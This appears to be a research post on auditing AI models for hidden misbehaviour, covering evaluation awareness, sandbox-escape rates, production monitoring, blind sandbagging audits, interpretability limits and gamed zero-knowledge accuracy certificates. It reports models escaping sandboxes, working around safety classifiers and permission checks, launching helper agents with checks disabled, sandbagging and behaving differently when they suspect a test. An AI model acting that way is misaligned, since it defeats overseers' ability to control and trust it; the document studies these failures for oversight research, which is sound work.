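Anthropic also uses internal evidence to measure evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, but Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's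 behaviour.

Awareness of the test could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour slightly or by a very large amount. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, and awareness suppressed all misbehaviour in 43% of them. The rate in the remaining transcripts is then 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. If awareness had instead affected 95% of transcripts and the investigator missed most of these cases, the rate in the rest would be 20%. Both figures assume that the unaffected transcripts are otherwise typical. Awareness might also make a model more reckless if it treats the test as having no stakes, and steering experiments on smaller models produced changes in both directions.

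Anthropic wants its models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. For an auditor, this is more useful to check than a lack of awareness, because a model that recognises every test can still be tested reliably if recognition doesn't change its behaviour. But comparing its aware and unaware transcripts isn't enough, since the most dramatic scenarios are probably both the most likely to elicit misbehaviour and the easiest to recognise as tests.

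A test of sandbox escapes shows why the size of the effect matters. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and models could solve most of them only by escaping. The table shows how often models used files or credentials from outside the sandbox, and what share of their behavioural audit transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness.

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts with awareness of 6 or more |
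|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The large drop in escapes came between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which have almost the same awareness scores. This is some evidence that behaviour really improved, and that the drop isn't just due to newer models recognising the test, although awareness in the sandbox scenarios may differ from awareness in the audit. The trait is still present, since 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is about 56 escapes.

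Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem, because the situations are not staged. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean up to 100 in a million. Monitoring found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception. But monitoring can miss behaviour that is hard to recognise, and a long-term plan is much harder to recognise than a skipped permission check.

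### An evaluator that gave no verdict

Heidari and colleagues describe an evaluator that declined to assess a model because the model mentioned being tested so often. The document they cite for this case appears to be Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

If so, the case also shows how much such remarks depend on the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated much less often than its predecessor. One evaluator could therefore have found the model too suspicious to assess while another found it less suspicious than the model before it.

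Declining was probably right. If an honest model and a deceptive one would both behave well once they recognised the test, good behaviour barely helps tell them apart. An evaluator limited to "flagged" or "clean" would probably have reported a clean result that meant very little. A third verdict, "inconclusive", avoids this. Anthropic used it for Mythos 5.1 on a test of covert influence campaigns, because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between strong models and measured effects on simulated people instead of real ones.

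Readers also have to check what an outside evaluator examined. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 names METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, as one of the model's outside testers. METR (2026) reports that it studied whether the model was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It tested the model on five tasks over ten business days and did not try to determine whether the model has any particular alignment property. The evaluation therefore provides almost no evidence about concealed goals, and METR does not suggest otherwise. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of the evaluation, though METR approved the final text.

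### Whether looking inside could settle the question

A deceptive model can write whatever its testers want to read, but disguising its computations seems much harder. Some people therefore hope that interpretability could one day show that a model has no concealed goal.

However, a failed search inside a model is ambiguous in the same way as a failed search of its behaviour. Even an almost complete explanation of the model might leave out the hidden trait. QwQ-32B has about 1.8 million neurons, so an explanation of 99.9% of them would leave out about 1,800. A single activation can be enough to record whether a trigger is present. Current methods explain far less than 99.9% of a model, and only approximately.

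The best reply is that nobody needs to know what the unexplained 0.1% of the model does if the model can run without it. Engineers could build a copy that contains only the parts they understand, check that it still does useful work, and deploy it. A hidden goal that depended on the unexplained part would no longer work. The developer could then cite how the copy was made as grounds for saying the goal is absent, without having to find it first.

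This works only if the explanation captures everything about the parts it keeps. Suppose researchers have labelled one internal feature "this text is in French", and the copy preserves the feature's exact value. The difference between 0.71 and 0.72 might carry information unrelated to French, and such details could preserve a concealed goal. A concealed goal could also arise from a combination of parts that each look harmless.

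Interpretability can be useful even when it is incomplete. Companies train a commercial model's outputs much more heavily than researchers train a model organism's, so asking a released model about its goals may work less well than experiments suggest. Training may affect internal activations less directly, so examining them could reveal cases that other methods miss. An auditor could combine this with reading the chain of thought, questioning several copies of the model separately, and setting traps. The combination makes the auditor less likely to miss a hidden trait, but it doesn't prove that the model has none.

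### Measuring the miss rate of a whole audit

People who rely on an audit need to know how often auditors miss a hidden trait after weighing all their evidence. A blind audit measures this directly. One team plants traits in some models, and another audits all the models without knowing which have them.

In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, a blind audit, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. Missing one of two is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, at 95% confidence. To show that an audit catches at least 90% of planted traits, auditors would have to catch 29 out of 29.

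Auditing 29 models with planted traits and 29 without would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, auditing all 58 models would take about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work.

Creating 29 planted traits that really differ would be harder. If the red team trained them all in the same way, the auditors might catch every one through the same side effect, and the result would be little evidence that they could catch other traits. Some of the models without planted traits should also have odd but harmless habits, since such habits caused many of the false alarms in the sandbagging game.

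One of Anthropic's four lines of evidence is its experience with adversarially designed training. This could help here if auditors examined the resulting models without knowing what to look for. The most informative figures would be how many of these models the full audit covered and how many it found the hidden trait in.

### A valid proof about the wrong data

An auditor may have to assess a model that its owner wants to keep secret. A cryptographic tool called a zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove a statement about the model without revealing its weights or training data. For example, a hospital could ask a supplier to prove that a diagnostic model is at least 95% accurate on an audit dataset, and the supplier couldn't fake the calculation.

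But the supplier may be able to build a model that does well only on that dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many published schemes allow this. An attacker could engineer the training data to obtain a certificate for a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new samples from the same distribution.

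The proof in such a case is valid. In an extreme version of the attack, a model memorises the answers to 1,000 audit questions and guesses on everything else. The certificate would correctly state that the model got all 1,000 questions right, but the hospital wants to know how the model will do on the next patient.

Luck and colleagues argue that a certificate should describe how the model will behave after deployment. They give formal security definitions for this purpose and a general protocol that they prove meets them. They say that most existing definitions don't require a guarantee to carry over from the audit dataset to other data from the same distribution.

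One way to close this gap is to make the supplier commit to a final model before anyone draws the audit examples. The supplier then can't prepare for them, so even a very small test exposes the attack. A model with 30% accuracy gets all of ten new examples right only about six times in a million. The hospital would also need proof that the model it receives is the one the supplier committed to.

New samples from the same distribution still won't reveal a backdoor that rarely fires, and the guarantee doesn't cover patients who differ from those in the audit distribution.

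Developers who test their own models have a similar problem even if nobody is cheating. If a company uses the same behavioural audit to guide training and to rate the finished model, the model may improve more on the audit's scenarios than elsewhere. Anthropic recognised this risk in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 but argued that there was little significant contamination or risk from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim for it. A developer could test that claim by having outsiders write new scenarios after training ends and comparing the model's scores on them with its scores on the usual audit.
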